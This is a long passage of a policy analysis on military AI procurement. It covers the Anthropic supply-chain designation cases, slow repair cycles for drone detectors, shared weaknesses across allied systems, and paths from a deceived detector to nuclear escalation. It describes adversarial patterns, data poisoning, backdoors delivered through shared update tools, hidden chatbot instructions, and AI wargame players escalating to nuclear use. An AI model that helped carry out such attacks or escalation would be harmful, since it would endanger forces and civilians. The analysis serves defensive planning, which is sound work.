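Anthropic went to court in California and Washington because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no reasonable basis to believe Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

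The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute behind that designation also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. It also reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

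The different wording of the laws explains part of the conflict. The courts also disagreed about the facts, since the D.C. Circuit found that failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public criticism, had led to the designation.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, thinks the Washington ruling could apply far beyond AI. A cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer over unpaid bills also has the power to disrupt a system. This supports the view that dependence on a supplier is an old problem. A learned model makes it harder to manage, because the buyer can't tell from the weights what a new version will refuse, and has to repeat its tests if it switches to another company's model.

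On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. While the September ruling stands, some contractors may have to identify where their government work uses Claude, including inside products bought from other suppliers, and report it or stop using it.

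## How a ten-year procurement horizon compounds the problem

A defence ministry plans and makes its purchases over a procurement horizon of about ten years and settles many of the details near the start. Changing a model inside an aircraft can therefore take much longer than the 180 days the Pentagon gave its departments to remove a chatbot. Attackers, enemy engineers and AI companies keep working in the meantime.

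### From requirement to retirement

Suppose the ministry began writing the drone's requirement in 2025, two years before placing the order. The rest of the drone's life might go like this:

| Stage | What the ministry fixes | What goes on changing outside |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement, 2025–2026 | The vehicles to detect, the flying height, the accuracy | The enemy's vehicles and camouflage |
| Contract, 2027 | The supplier, the price, who may alter the model | Suppliers' owners, terms and finances |
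| Data collection, 2028–2029 | The pictures, the labels, the foundation model | Newer foundation models, new enemy equipment |
| Qualification, 2030–2031 | One set of weights on one camera and one computer | Published attacks on the same foundation model |
| Fielding, 2032 | The first version in service and the analysts' training | The enemy's knowledge, as drones crash or get shot down |
| Upgrades, 2033–2050s | Each new version, within the limits of the computer on board | All of the above |
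| Retirement, 2050s | The end of support | Attacks that may still work on the next drone |

The requirement might list 40 types of vehicle the detector must find. If the enemy brings in a new launcher in 2029, the maker can still meet the contract with a detector that was never trained on it. The Defence Committee's report of January 2025 found that the British ministry tends to specify technical details too early. Keith Dear, a witness to the committee, suggested contracting for an outcome instead. For the drone, that could mean paying for success in yearly trials against whatever the enemy is using at the time.

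The supplier may not last as long as the drone. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the committee that fewer than one in five British AI start-ups survive four years or more. The drone is first used five years after it is ordered, so a start-up that wrote its detector could well have closed by 2032. A ministry would pick a stronger company than the average start-up, and the contract would help keep that company in business, but someone else may still have to maintain the model.

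When the drone reaches its first unit, its newest training pictures are about three years old and its foundation model is about four. The enemy can now start recovering wrecked drones and watching which of its own vehicles get hit. It therefore gets its best chance to study the detector after most decisions about it are final.

If the maker builds the next drone's detector by retraining the current one, some of the old weaknesses will probably carry over even after the current drone is retired.

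### How long programmes take

This timetable is optimistic. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government spending for Congress, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. The 43 major programmes that had already fielded a first usable version took an average of 11 years from programme start to do so. Another 17 expected to need more than 12 years, and a further 15 had given no date or kept it secret. GAO expects the average to rise as late programmes report new delays. On 3 December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* put the average at 12 years and called it too slow to keep pace with advancing technology.

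If the drone took 11 years from 2025, it would arrive in 2036 instead of 2032, and pictures collected in 2029 would be seven years old. GAO's averages include submarines and nuclear missiles, so a small drone should take less time. But uncrewed aircraft run late too. The US Navy's carrier-based MQ-25 is two and a half years behind schedule for its first operational use, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026).

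Britain's figure of 10 to 15 years is rougher because it is an expert's estimate rather than a measured average, though it fits the American data. Emma Lewell-Buck of the Defence Committee cited it in the Commons in January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe had given the committee the same range.

Equipment then stays in service for decades. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, a 1950s design, through the 2050s. An old aircraft can get new parts, but each may require a long programme. The Air Force is replacing the radar on all 76 bombers. Although the new model already flies on some fighters, production is starting nearly 31 months late. To control costs, the programme dropped five of the 25 radar functions it had planned to connect to the aircraft. If the drone got a new camera, the maker would also have to retrain and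 retest the detector, because the pictures would look different.

Conditions at the front change much faster. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the Defence Committee that a drone lasts only a few weeks on the battlefield before the other side learns to defeat it. Jamming and changes of tactics account for some of that, so we can't infer that a new attack on a learned detector appears every few weeks.

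GAO blames much of the delay on what it calls linear development, in which officials fix the requirements first and then measure progress against them for years. One example is the software meant to control GPS satellites from the ground. In late 2025, after 13 years and more than $7 billion, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it.

### How often the enemy would have a working attack

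A simple model shows what slow repair does over a long service life. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the enemy finds an attack on the detector that works in the field. Nobody has measured this chance, so the 10% is only an illustration. The chance of at least one such discovery in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Over 20 years, it is 88%. The fleet isn't vulnerable for all of that time, because the maker can repair the detector. A 10% yearly chance means that the enemy needs ten years on average to find an attack. If the maker then takes r years to repair the detector and the enemy has to start again, the share of time in which the enemy has a working attack is, in the long run,

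exposed share = r / (1/q + r)

where q is the yearly chance of a discovery. With q = 0.10 and a repair time of 18 months, this is 1.5 / (10 + 1.5), or about 13%. With a repair time of one month, it is less than 1%.

| Yearly chance of a usable attack | Chance of at least one in ten years | Exposed, 18-month repair | Exposed, 6-month repair | Exposed, 1-month repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
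| 10% | 65% | 13% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 97% | 31% | 13% | 2.4% |

The first row is closer to the view of Zhang and colleagues at RAND, who doubted that these attacks would often work outdoors. If they are right, slow repair makes little difference. The table also shows that a ministry could cut its repair time from 18 months to six and gain nothing if attackers became three times as successful.

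The model makes several generous assumptions, including that the repair starts on the day the enemy finds the attack. But the drone gives no alert when it misses a launcher. If the operators took a year to notice, the exposed share would be 20% with an 18-month repair and nearly 10% with a one-month repair. Slow detection would therefore remove part of the benefit of a quick repair.

It also assumes that every repair works and forces the enemy to start over. That may be wrong, because attackers beat each repaired version of the Go program KataGo with a variation on the earlier attack. If the drone's enemy could adapt its pattern in the same way, the second attack would take much less time to develop than the first.

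Finally, the model assumes that the enemy uses an attack once it has one. An enemy might instead save it for the first day of a war, and the ministry would then have no reason to start a repair. If the weights stayed the same for ten years, there would be a 65% chance that the enemy had such an attack by the end. Routine updates could help even if the ministry didn't know about the attack, because a new version sometimes breaks attacks designed for the old one. If a yearly update broke every old attack, the chance would never rise above 10%. Updates are unlikely to be that reliable, but frequent ones would still reduce the risk.

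### Why AI could raise the yearly chance

The 10% may not stay constant if AI takes over much of the work of finding attacks. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a related scenario for submarines as an illustration rather than a forecast. In this scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. By 2040, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, the science of finding submarines is 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

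Attacks on a vehicle detector may be easier to automate than research on sonar. Pruet and colleagues argue that deep learning can solve any problem where success is measurable, given enough data and computing power. An attacker with a copy of the detector can measure success by counting the launchers it misses in a set of pictures. An AI system could design a pattern, then test and revise it in simulation thousands of times a day. People would still have to paint the pattern on a vehicle and photograph it from the air, and many of the published attacks failed at that stage.

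If the average wait for a usable attack fell from ten years to one, a fleet would be exposed 60% of the time if repairs took 18 months, and about 8% of the time if they took one month. The maker can also use AI to look for weaknesses before the enemy does and to help label new pictures. But an attacker can use a new pattern as soon as it works, whereas the maker's new version still has to be tested and installed on every aircraft. AI will probably speed up the attacker's work more than it speeds up testing and installation.

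### Why a repair takes so long

Zhang and colleagues expected a fix to take days or weeks to develop, but the drone's repair could still take 18 months. For example, the maker might need four months to collect and label new pictures, two to agree a change to the contract, one to retrain the detector (the only step that changes its weights), six to requalify it and five to install it across the fleet.

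If an enemy starts painting a new pattern on its launchers, the model's maker needs pictures of them. Some of the best may belong to another contractor or an ally, because much useful defence data is held outside the ministry. Different owners also label data differently. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that one service often can't retrain a model on another's data without reformatting and relabelling it. American test rules also require the government to test a model on data that the contractor didn't use for training, so someone has to find enough pictures of the new pattern for two separate collections.

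The software then needs approval. Courtney reports that all three US services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. The Army may have to authorise the same software more than once, since approval for an office network doesn't cover a computer in the field. The Navy has no duty to accept, or even read, the results if the Air Force has already tested a model. These approvals cover only the use of a network, and an aircraft also has to pass flight and weapons tests.

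Even after all this testing, a retrained detector could pass and still fail against a slightly different pattern because, according to Courtney, the Pentagon's rules for testing AI don't require a team to attack the model before approval. The Pentagon's test policies are also poorly suited to repeated changes. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that a 2025 GAO review found the policies did not fully follow leading practice on testing in repeated cycles and involving testers early.

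The computer on board limits what the maker can install. If the drone's camera takes 30 pictures a second, the detector has about 33 milliseconds for each, and the current version might need 25. More robust networks tend to be larger, and one with twice as much arithmetic would need 50 milliseconds, so the drone could examine only 20 pictures a second. The ministry would have to accept the lower rate, choose a weaker repair or fit a new computer. A new computer might draw more power and give off more heat than the aircraft was designed for, which would require more flight tests.

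The ministry may not have the right to make the repair itself. Courtney notes that commercial licences can restrict a model to particular programmes, users or settings, and that older contracts may not make clear whether another service can use it. If only the original maker can alter the detector, the ministry has to accept the maker's price and wait its turn. Witnesses to the Defence Committee raised the same worry about dependence on one vendor.

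Long service also produces variants. By 2042, the fleet might have three types of camera and two types of computer, making six combinations. Each camera produces slightly different pictures and each computer may need its own version of the model, so good results on one combination don't guarantee good results on the others. If the ministry has one test aircraft and needs a month for each combination, that accounts for the six months of requalification. Hiring more testers would help, but most of the American programmes that GAO surveyed were already short of staff.

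Some military software changes faster. The Pentagon's Project Maven developed its software in 90-day cycles, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. If the drone's maker could complete a repair in 90 days, the exposed share in the model would fall to 2.4%. But Maven's analysts work on ground computers, which are easier to update than a fleet of aircraft. Other programmes may also have learned little from Maven, because the Pentagon had no policy of systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended such a policy, and the Pentagon agreed.

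### The case for waiting

If repairs are this slow, one answer is to delay buying a system until it needs fewer of them. The researchers who gave evidence to Parliament in 2020 warned against premature purchases, and GAO's figures on fast-track programmes partly support that warning. These programmes are meant to produce a working prototype or start fielding equipment within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 that GAO examined began with immature technology, some of it still at the proof-of-concept stage. Seven of the eight current fast-track programmes that GAO assessed still have immature technology. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years.

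According to Military Times, Shelby Oakley, the GAO director responsible for this work, told Defense News that programmes were using the fast track to develop technology when it was meant for getting equipment to troops. Oakley said this is why weapons aren't arriving any faster. GAO recommends that fast-track programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed.

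GAO generally counts a technology as mature once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The drone's detector could meet that standard over an exercise ground and still miss a launcher with a pattern on its roof designed to fool it. Nobody knows when detectors will be ready in the stronger sense of being secure against a determined attacker. Robust classifiers have improved a lot since 2017, but they are still a long way from a detector that a ministry could use for 20 years without updating it.

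Waiting also has military drawbacks. In June 2026, GAO pointed out that every month of delay leaves troops relying on older, less capable equipment for longer. A ministry that waits will also collect fewer pictures from its own cameras and learn less about how its models fail. It will need those pictures and that experience when it buys.

### The case for speed

In a strategy signed on 9 January 2026, the Pentagon says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. It also tells programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that another company can replace a part without the main contractor's help.

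Modular design would shorten the drone's repairs. The 30-day target is mainly for general-purpose commercial models, but a similar rule for detectors would force the ministry to build a quick route for updates, which it could also use in an emergency. Frequent updates would also give the enemy less time to use each attack.

The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must remove. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. According to Air University, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in these areas as "operational risks". The strategy orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI and how much people use it, but sets no comparable measure for how well a model withstands attack. Courtney adds that the monthly reports concentrate on new systems, so a model already in service could get steadily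 worse without appearing in them.

The independent office that tests weapons may not keep up with the push to field them faster. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO reached this conclusion in June, about a year after Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by roughly half.

A rushed update can do more damage than the attack it prevents. Suppose the drone normally finds 95% of launchers, and an attack hides a fifth of those it would have found. Its detection rate falls by 19 percentage points while the attack works. If the fleet is exposed for 13% of the time, the average loss is about 2.5 points. An untested update that lowered the detection rate from 95% to 92% would be worse on average, because the 3-point loss would apply all the time. The 2.5-point average understates the harm of slow repair, because an enemy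 would use its attack when it mattered most. Still, a ministry can't skip the six months of testing and count all of the reduced exposure as a gain, because the untested update may find fewer launchers.

The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain's Ten Year Rule* (2024) argues that delay is the greater danger. The free-market think tank told the Defence Committee that the Ministry of Defence should use AI now, without waiting for its data strategy, large hand-labelled datasets or secure cloud computing. It recommends training on whatever data are available, including public data, with methods that need few labels. It also wants the ministry to buy software separately from hardware, and to let users test products early and drop those that fail.

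Separate contracts could help the ministry replace the drone's detector without renegotiating the whole aircraft. The advice on data is riskier, because public pictures are the easiest for an enemy to poison and a maker with few hand-labelled pictures has less to test the result against. The institute's point about secure cloud computing was reasonable. The ministry had promised a cloud for secret data by 2022 and missed the target, so a programme that waited for it would have lost time.

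The Defence Committee reached a similar conclusion a year later. It urged the ministry to become more comfortable with risk and welcomed a policy the ministry calls spiral development, in which a basic version is fielded quickly and improved in steps. Soare told the committee that officials try to avoid purchases they might regret but overlook the military capability they lose through excessive caution. Black agreed that reluctance to try new things could erode Britain's advantage, though he also saw good reasons for caution, including safety.

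The committee's evidence is stronger on the harm caused by delay than on the risks of buying quickly. The committee left questions about safe and reliable use to an earlier House of Lords inquiry and didn't invite evidence on them. Five of the eleven witnesses who appeared in person came from companies that sell defence technology, including Anduril and Palantir. They know how slow the ministry is, but they also benefit if it buys sooner.

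| | Wait until the technology is ready | Buy fast and update often |
|---|---|---|
| For the drone | Fly it with an ordinary camera and add a detector later | Install a basic detector now and replace it every few months |
| Gain | Fewer weaknesses at the start and more time to test | Earlier use, newer training pictures, less time for an enemy to exploit an attack |
| Risk | Troops go without, and the detector may never be secure enough | Weak testing, new faults and more chances to poison the data |
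| What has to go right | Research has to make models much more robust | Updates have to keep coming for 20 years, with proper tests each time |

Buying fast is most dangerous if the updates then stop. The ministry would be left with an immature detector that takes 18 months to repair, and the supplier might lose interest once it had been paid. Buying early is easier than sustaining 20 years of updates, because a minister can order the purchase with one signature, while the updates need money, staff and test aircraft every year.

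The two remedies conflict less if they apply to different parts of the aircraft. GAO itself asks for mature technology at the start, followed by a basic version that developers keep improving with users' help. The airframe, radio and engine change slowly, so the ministry can wait until they are ready. It could leave spare power and space for a better computer, and make the detector separately replaceable. Britain's next fighter programme has a similar aim. Richard Berthon, the official in charge, told the Defence Committee that its open design would make new technology much easier to add. The drone's contract would also need to give the ministry the right to replace the detector, which the design alone would not.

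## How a technical weakness becomes a risk to a state and its allies

A ministry that has the right to replace its drones' detector may well pick one that its allies already use. The allies can then split the cost, pool their pictures and read each other's reports. Their drones will also have the same weaknesses, so an enemy that learns to hide a launcher from one country's drones can hide it from every ally's.

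### Backups that fail together

Suppose four systems watch the same road: the ministry's drone, an ally's drone, a patrol aircraft and a satellite. Each has a learned detector, and the enemy has a 10% chance of defeating each one on the first night of a war. If the four chances are independent, the enemy defeats all four with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If the four systems share one model and one flaw, the probability is 1 in 10. This is a common-mode failure, the failure of many systems at once because they share the same flawed part.

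Systems can also share only part of their risk. For example, the four detectors might come from different makers who all started from the same foundation model. The middle row of the table assumes a 2% chance that the enemy can defeat all four by attacking that model, plus enough separate risk to keep each detector's total at 10%.

| | No system fails | At least one fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
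| Independent detectors | 65.6% | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| Same foundation model | 69.7% | 30.3% | 2.0% |
| Same model and same flaw | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Even this small overlap makes a complete failure 200 times as likely as with independent detectors. But the average number of failures is 0.4 in every row, so sharing doesn't make the systems worse on average. Sharing helps if the four systems watch different stretches of border and the army needs all of them, because all four work 90% of the time instead of 66%. It is a serious disadvantage on a single road, where one working system would be enough.

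The 10% might not stay at 10% either. The enemy would probably put more effort into finding an attack that works on four countries' equipment. The enemy also needs only one copy of the model to practise on. If each of four allies has a 5% chance per year of losing a copy to a spy or a crash, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. On the other hand, four ministries can afford more testing than one.

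When many institutions use the same model, they all make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out this general problem in 2021, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts. Buying from different suppliers may help less than a buyer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

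Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to nearly 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can also fail together because a task is hard. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but any model may tend to pick certain wrong answers. They also didn't test vehicle detectors. Both causes matter for the four systems on the road. A launcher under a thick net is hard for any camera to see, so four unrelated detectors might all miss it. Buying a fifth detector from another company wouldn't help much, but a radar might.

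### What allies already share

NATO has bought one AI-enabled command system for its main military headquarters, SHAPE. Its communications agency finalised the purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO held no competition, and a SHAPE representative said nine member countries were already using Maven, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026.

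Forsal's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* reports on a Times interview with Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business. He said that in a war with Russia, NATO would use Maven to build its shared picture of the battlefield and choose targets. He has an interest in making the product sound indispensable, but NATO's description also lists targeting, planning and awareness of the battlefield among Maven's uses.

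Maven supports several models, including some from Mistral and Meta (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). An attack that defeats one wouldn't necessarily defeat the others, so the middle row of the table is probably a better comparison than the bottom one. The platform also combines data from across the alliance, so a false report from one member could reach commanders from all the others. NATO keeps the data on its own servers, which gives it more control over the system but doesn't make a false report easier to spot.

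TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports that Germany and France have not adopted Maven in their own forces, amid worries about dependence on an American company. This may also protect the alliance against a common-mode failure, since German and French headquarters could notice something that Maven's users miss. That protection would be weaker if they relied on SHAPE for their picture of the battlefield.

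AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the UK and the US, shares models more directly. All three countries fly the P-8 patrol aircraft, which drops floating listening devices called sonobuoys to detect submarines. In 2024 the US had 120 P-8s, Australia 12 and Britain nine, according to the Australian Naval Institute. British algorithms first processed data aboard American patrol aircraft in late 2023, according to the British defence laboratory Dstl. In 2025 an Australian P-8 flew with jointly developed algorithms that analyse sounds from all three countries' sonobuoys, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

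If all 141 aircraft ran the same version and an enemy learned how to make a submarine sound harmless to it, all three countries' crews could miss the submarine. But the aircraft don't all run it yet. In June 2026 a British minister said the algorithms would fly on British P-8s in the future and that Britain was meanwhile learning from its partners' experience, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026). Crews are also a safeguard. The officer responsible for the AI's safe use in Australia called it "a helper, not a decider" in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

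The partners are also developing an AI Toolbox for quickly training, retraining and sharing models, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026). The toolbox could deliver a repair or a backdoor to all three countries in the time one of them now needs. A country that waited a month before installing each update could see whether it caused trouble elsewhere, but its aircraft would meanwhile stay exposed to any attack the update was supposed to stop.

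Allies may also share weaknesses through their data. British companies can now train on Ukraine's battlefield pictures, and Germany has its own data partnership with Ukraine. If those pictures show few launchers in jungle, detectors built by competing companies in both countries could have the same difficulty finding launchers there. On 22 September 2026 Britain also announced an AI partnership with the US, partly to help their forces work together. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) warns that Britain relies on American technology but has little influence over the companies that make it.

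There appears to be no publicly known case of one flaw in a learned model disabling several allies' systems at once. The purchases show that allies are creating the conditions for such a failure, but not how often it will happen.

### RAND Europe's study for the Foreign Office

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which its European arm wrote for the UK Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* analyses five scenarios and presents five findings, on credibility, the offence-defence balance, attribution, non-state actors and nuclear command.

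On credibility, RAND finds that AI systems' vulnerability, even if it is only perceived, undermines faith in British defence among both adversaries and allies. Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes. Suppose a leader expects to gain G from a successful attack and lose C from a failed one. Attacking looks worthwhile if

p·G > (1 − p)·C

where p is the leader's own estimate of the chance of success. If failure would cost three times as much as success would bring, p has to exceed 75%. A leader who puts it at 60% is deterred. If engineers then persuade the leader that they can blind the ministry's drones, the estimate might rise to 80%, even if the trick wouldn't work outdoors. An ally who heard the same rumour might stop relying on the drones' reports.

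RAND also finds that these attacks may favour offence over defence. One plausible reason is that an attacker can choose when to use a hidden flaw, while the defender has to guard against it all the time. The finding is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues at RAND had judged many such attacks impractical in 2022.

People may struggle to tell an ordinary malfunction from an attack, or to identify the attacker, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Cheaper tools make this worse because non-state groups also become possible suspects. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, likewise argues that breaking into an AI system needn't take much money or expertise. This seems more convincing for some attacks than others. A small group could easily post a web page with hidden instructions for a chatbot, but it would struggle to design and test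 a pattern that hides a launcher from a drone.

RAND's last finding is about entanglement, where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications systems. If one satellite relays orders to both, an attack meant to disrupt conventional forces could also cut off nuclear forces.

Scenarios like these can show how a danger might arise, but not how likely it is. Wargames can have the same limitation even when they produce numbers. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes games in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first two versions, even after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. In earlier games by Kenneth Payne, 95% of the simulations included tactical nuclear use. The designers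 of the newer games changed more than one rule and ran each version only a few times, so they couldn't say which difference mattered.

### The Atlantic Council's scenarios

Kunertova's report for the Atlantic Council sorts possible futures by whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes adversaries feel more threatened.

| | Adversaries feel no more threatened | Adversaries feel more threatened |
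|---|---|---|
| **AI gives a real advantage** | Guarded opportunism: existing cyber practices keep the risks manageable | Brave new world: escalation spirals, and some states come to accept nuclear weapons as a way to disable electronics |
| **AI gives no decisive advantage** | AI fatigue: an unlikely case, included for comparison | Minority report: states race for advantages that don't exist |

Kunertova considers guarded opportunism the most plausible scenario and brave new world the most dangerous, but assigns no probabilities. Even under guarded opportunism, sabotage of cables and intrusions into data centres become routine, and NATO responds slowly to some cyberattacks because it has to ask member governments to carry out certain operations.

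In Minority Report, the danger does not depend on a successful attack on a model. Leaders overestimate their opponents' AI, mistake exercises for preparations to attack and rush to deploy unfinished weapons. This fits RAND's point about perceived vulnerability, except that here leaders misjudge strength. In a paper published years earlier, RAND also warned that beliefs about AI's capabilities could affect deterrence whether or not those capabilities existed.

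Kunertova's experts rated people as the weakest element of military AI and computing hardware as the least vulnerable. Flaws in models still matter, because people under time pressure may rely more on a model that an enemy has already compromised.

The guarded opportunism scenario depends heavily on quick attribution. In it, better engineering and a better understanding of AI help NATO detect interference, identify who did it and recover sooner. But Kunertova also warns that as AI systems grow more complex, outsiders' interference becomes harder to distinguish from an accident. RAND's *Infinite Potential* provides some indirect evidence on attribution from seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acting as US officials faced a Chinese influence campaign that grew into physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and they struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond.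 They also found that allies lacked ways to coordinate a response. The games didn't involve a deceived detector, which might be easier or harder to investigate.

At the Atlantic Council's workshop, experts discussed how to respond to a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and agreed that using a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse over NATO territory would be unacceptable. They thought escalation would depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether the attacker used AI. This is reassuring about attacks that everyone can recognise, as the participants could, but officials whose own detector fails may not know that an attack has taken place.

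### From a blind drone to a nuclear alert

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed sides have moved troops to a shared border. An escalation could go like this:

1. Drones from three allied countries lose track of 30 enemy launchers. All three run the same detector, but commanders take their agreement as confirmation that something has changed on the ground.
2. Engineers can't say whether the launchers have left, new nets have confused the detector or the enemy has attacked it. They need several hours and more pictures.
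3. The launchers could fire within one hour. Commanders send crewed aircraft to look for them and put their own missile units on alert.
4. The other side had only put up nets against the weather. It doesn't know that the drones are blind, so it takes the aircraft and the alert for preparations to strike and moves its launchers into a forest.
5. A radar picks up the move, which seems to confirm that an attack is coming. The allies jam the network that the launchers use.
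6. Nuclear forces use the same network. Officers who lose contact with them can't tell whether the jamming is aimed at the launchers or is the start of a nuclear attack.

The judgement in step 2 depends less on evidence from the drones than on what officials already expect. If a is the chance that an attack causes such a failure on a given day, and m is the chance that a malfunction does, then after a failure

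probability of an attack ≈ a / (a + m)

In peacetime, the chance that a malfunction causes the system to fail might be 1 in 500, and the chance that an attack does might be 1 in 50,000, so a failure has about a 1% chance of being an attack. If officials in a crisis raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same failure looks 83% likely to be one. But crises also make malfunctions more likely, since troops move to new places and hide their vehicles in new ways. If the chance of a malfunction rises to 1 in 50, the figure drops to 33%. Officials who consider the enemy's intentions but overlook the higher chance of a malfunction will be far too confident that they were attacked.

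Other research supports parts of this path. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) argues that military AI can affect nuclear escalation even outside nuclear weapon systems. It can shorten decision time, and opaque advice can bias a commander towards acting. Autonomous systems that could find and destroy nuclear weapons may also make a state doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike. Saltini adds that a state whose networked conventional forces collapse might, in an extreme case, consider limited nuclear use to restore deterrence. Both arguments concern possible events rather than past crises.

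A third party could also start the sequence. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) explains the old problem of catalytic war, in which an outsider deliberately provokes or worsens a conflict between two nuclear-armed states. In this case, the outsider would only have to deceive the drones and let the two sides blame each other.

The sequence can also stop at many points. The commanders could wait for another sensor, telephone the other side or send an unarmed aircraft. When a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, officials checked the report in time. If each of the five transitions in the list had a 50% chance, an initial failure would lead to the whole sequence about 3% of the time. At 80% each, it would do so about 33% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the chance could be far below 3% if officials have practised for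 such a failure.

### Whether the danger cancels out

Opponents may attack these models even if their own weapons have the same weaknesses. Russia and China are also putting learned models into weapons, and fear of retaliation might stop either side from attacking the other's. But nuclear deterrence works partly because each side expects to be able to hit back after a first strike. An army whose drones have just lost the ability to detect targets may be less able to hit back, so mutual weakness could give both sides a reason to attack first. The weakness may also be unequal. An opponent that still relies on human spotters loses less if detectors fail on both sides, and Saltini expects cyberattacks on AI to appeal to weaker states as a cheap way to challenge stronger ones.

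The objection that forces adapt has better support. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. Ukraine has also kept fighting through years of jamming and changing drone tactics. But Sulmeyer expects AI to give cyber operations more strategic effect, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts, so the past record may become a poorer guide.

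Shared equipment can speed up adaptation. If each of four allies independently has a 20% chance per month of noticing that the detector is missing launchers, there is a 59% chance that at least one will notice in a given month. The others benefit only if that ally tells them, which means admitting a weakness in its own defences. Adaptation also helps more in a long war than in a crisis that lasts a weekend.

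The remaining objection is that a state without AI is in danger too. The Defence Committee's 2025 report to UK Parliament said AI could bring "a decisive advantage in military competition and conflict". Suppose analysts working without a detector find 60% of launchers in time, and analysts with one find 95%. The enemy has a 10% chance of defeating the detector on the first night, which would leave analysts who have come to depend on it finding only 20%. The expected share with the detector is

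0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

On average, the state is much better off with the detector, even though its worst night is three times as bad as it would be without one. If its analysts could still find 60% without help, the average would rise to 91.5% and the worst night would be no worse than with no detector. To keep that skill, they would have to keep practising without the detector, even in years when it seemed to work perfectly.

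## What buyers can require, and how much it helps

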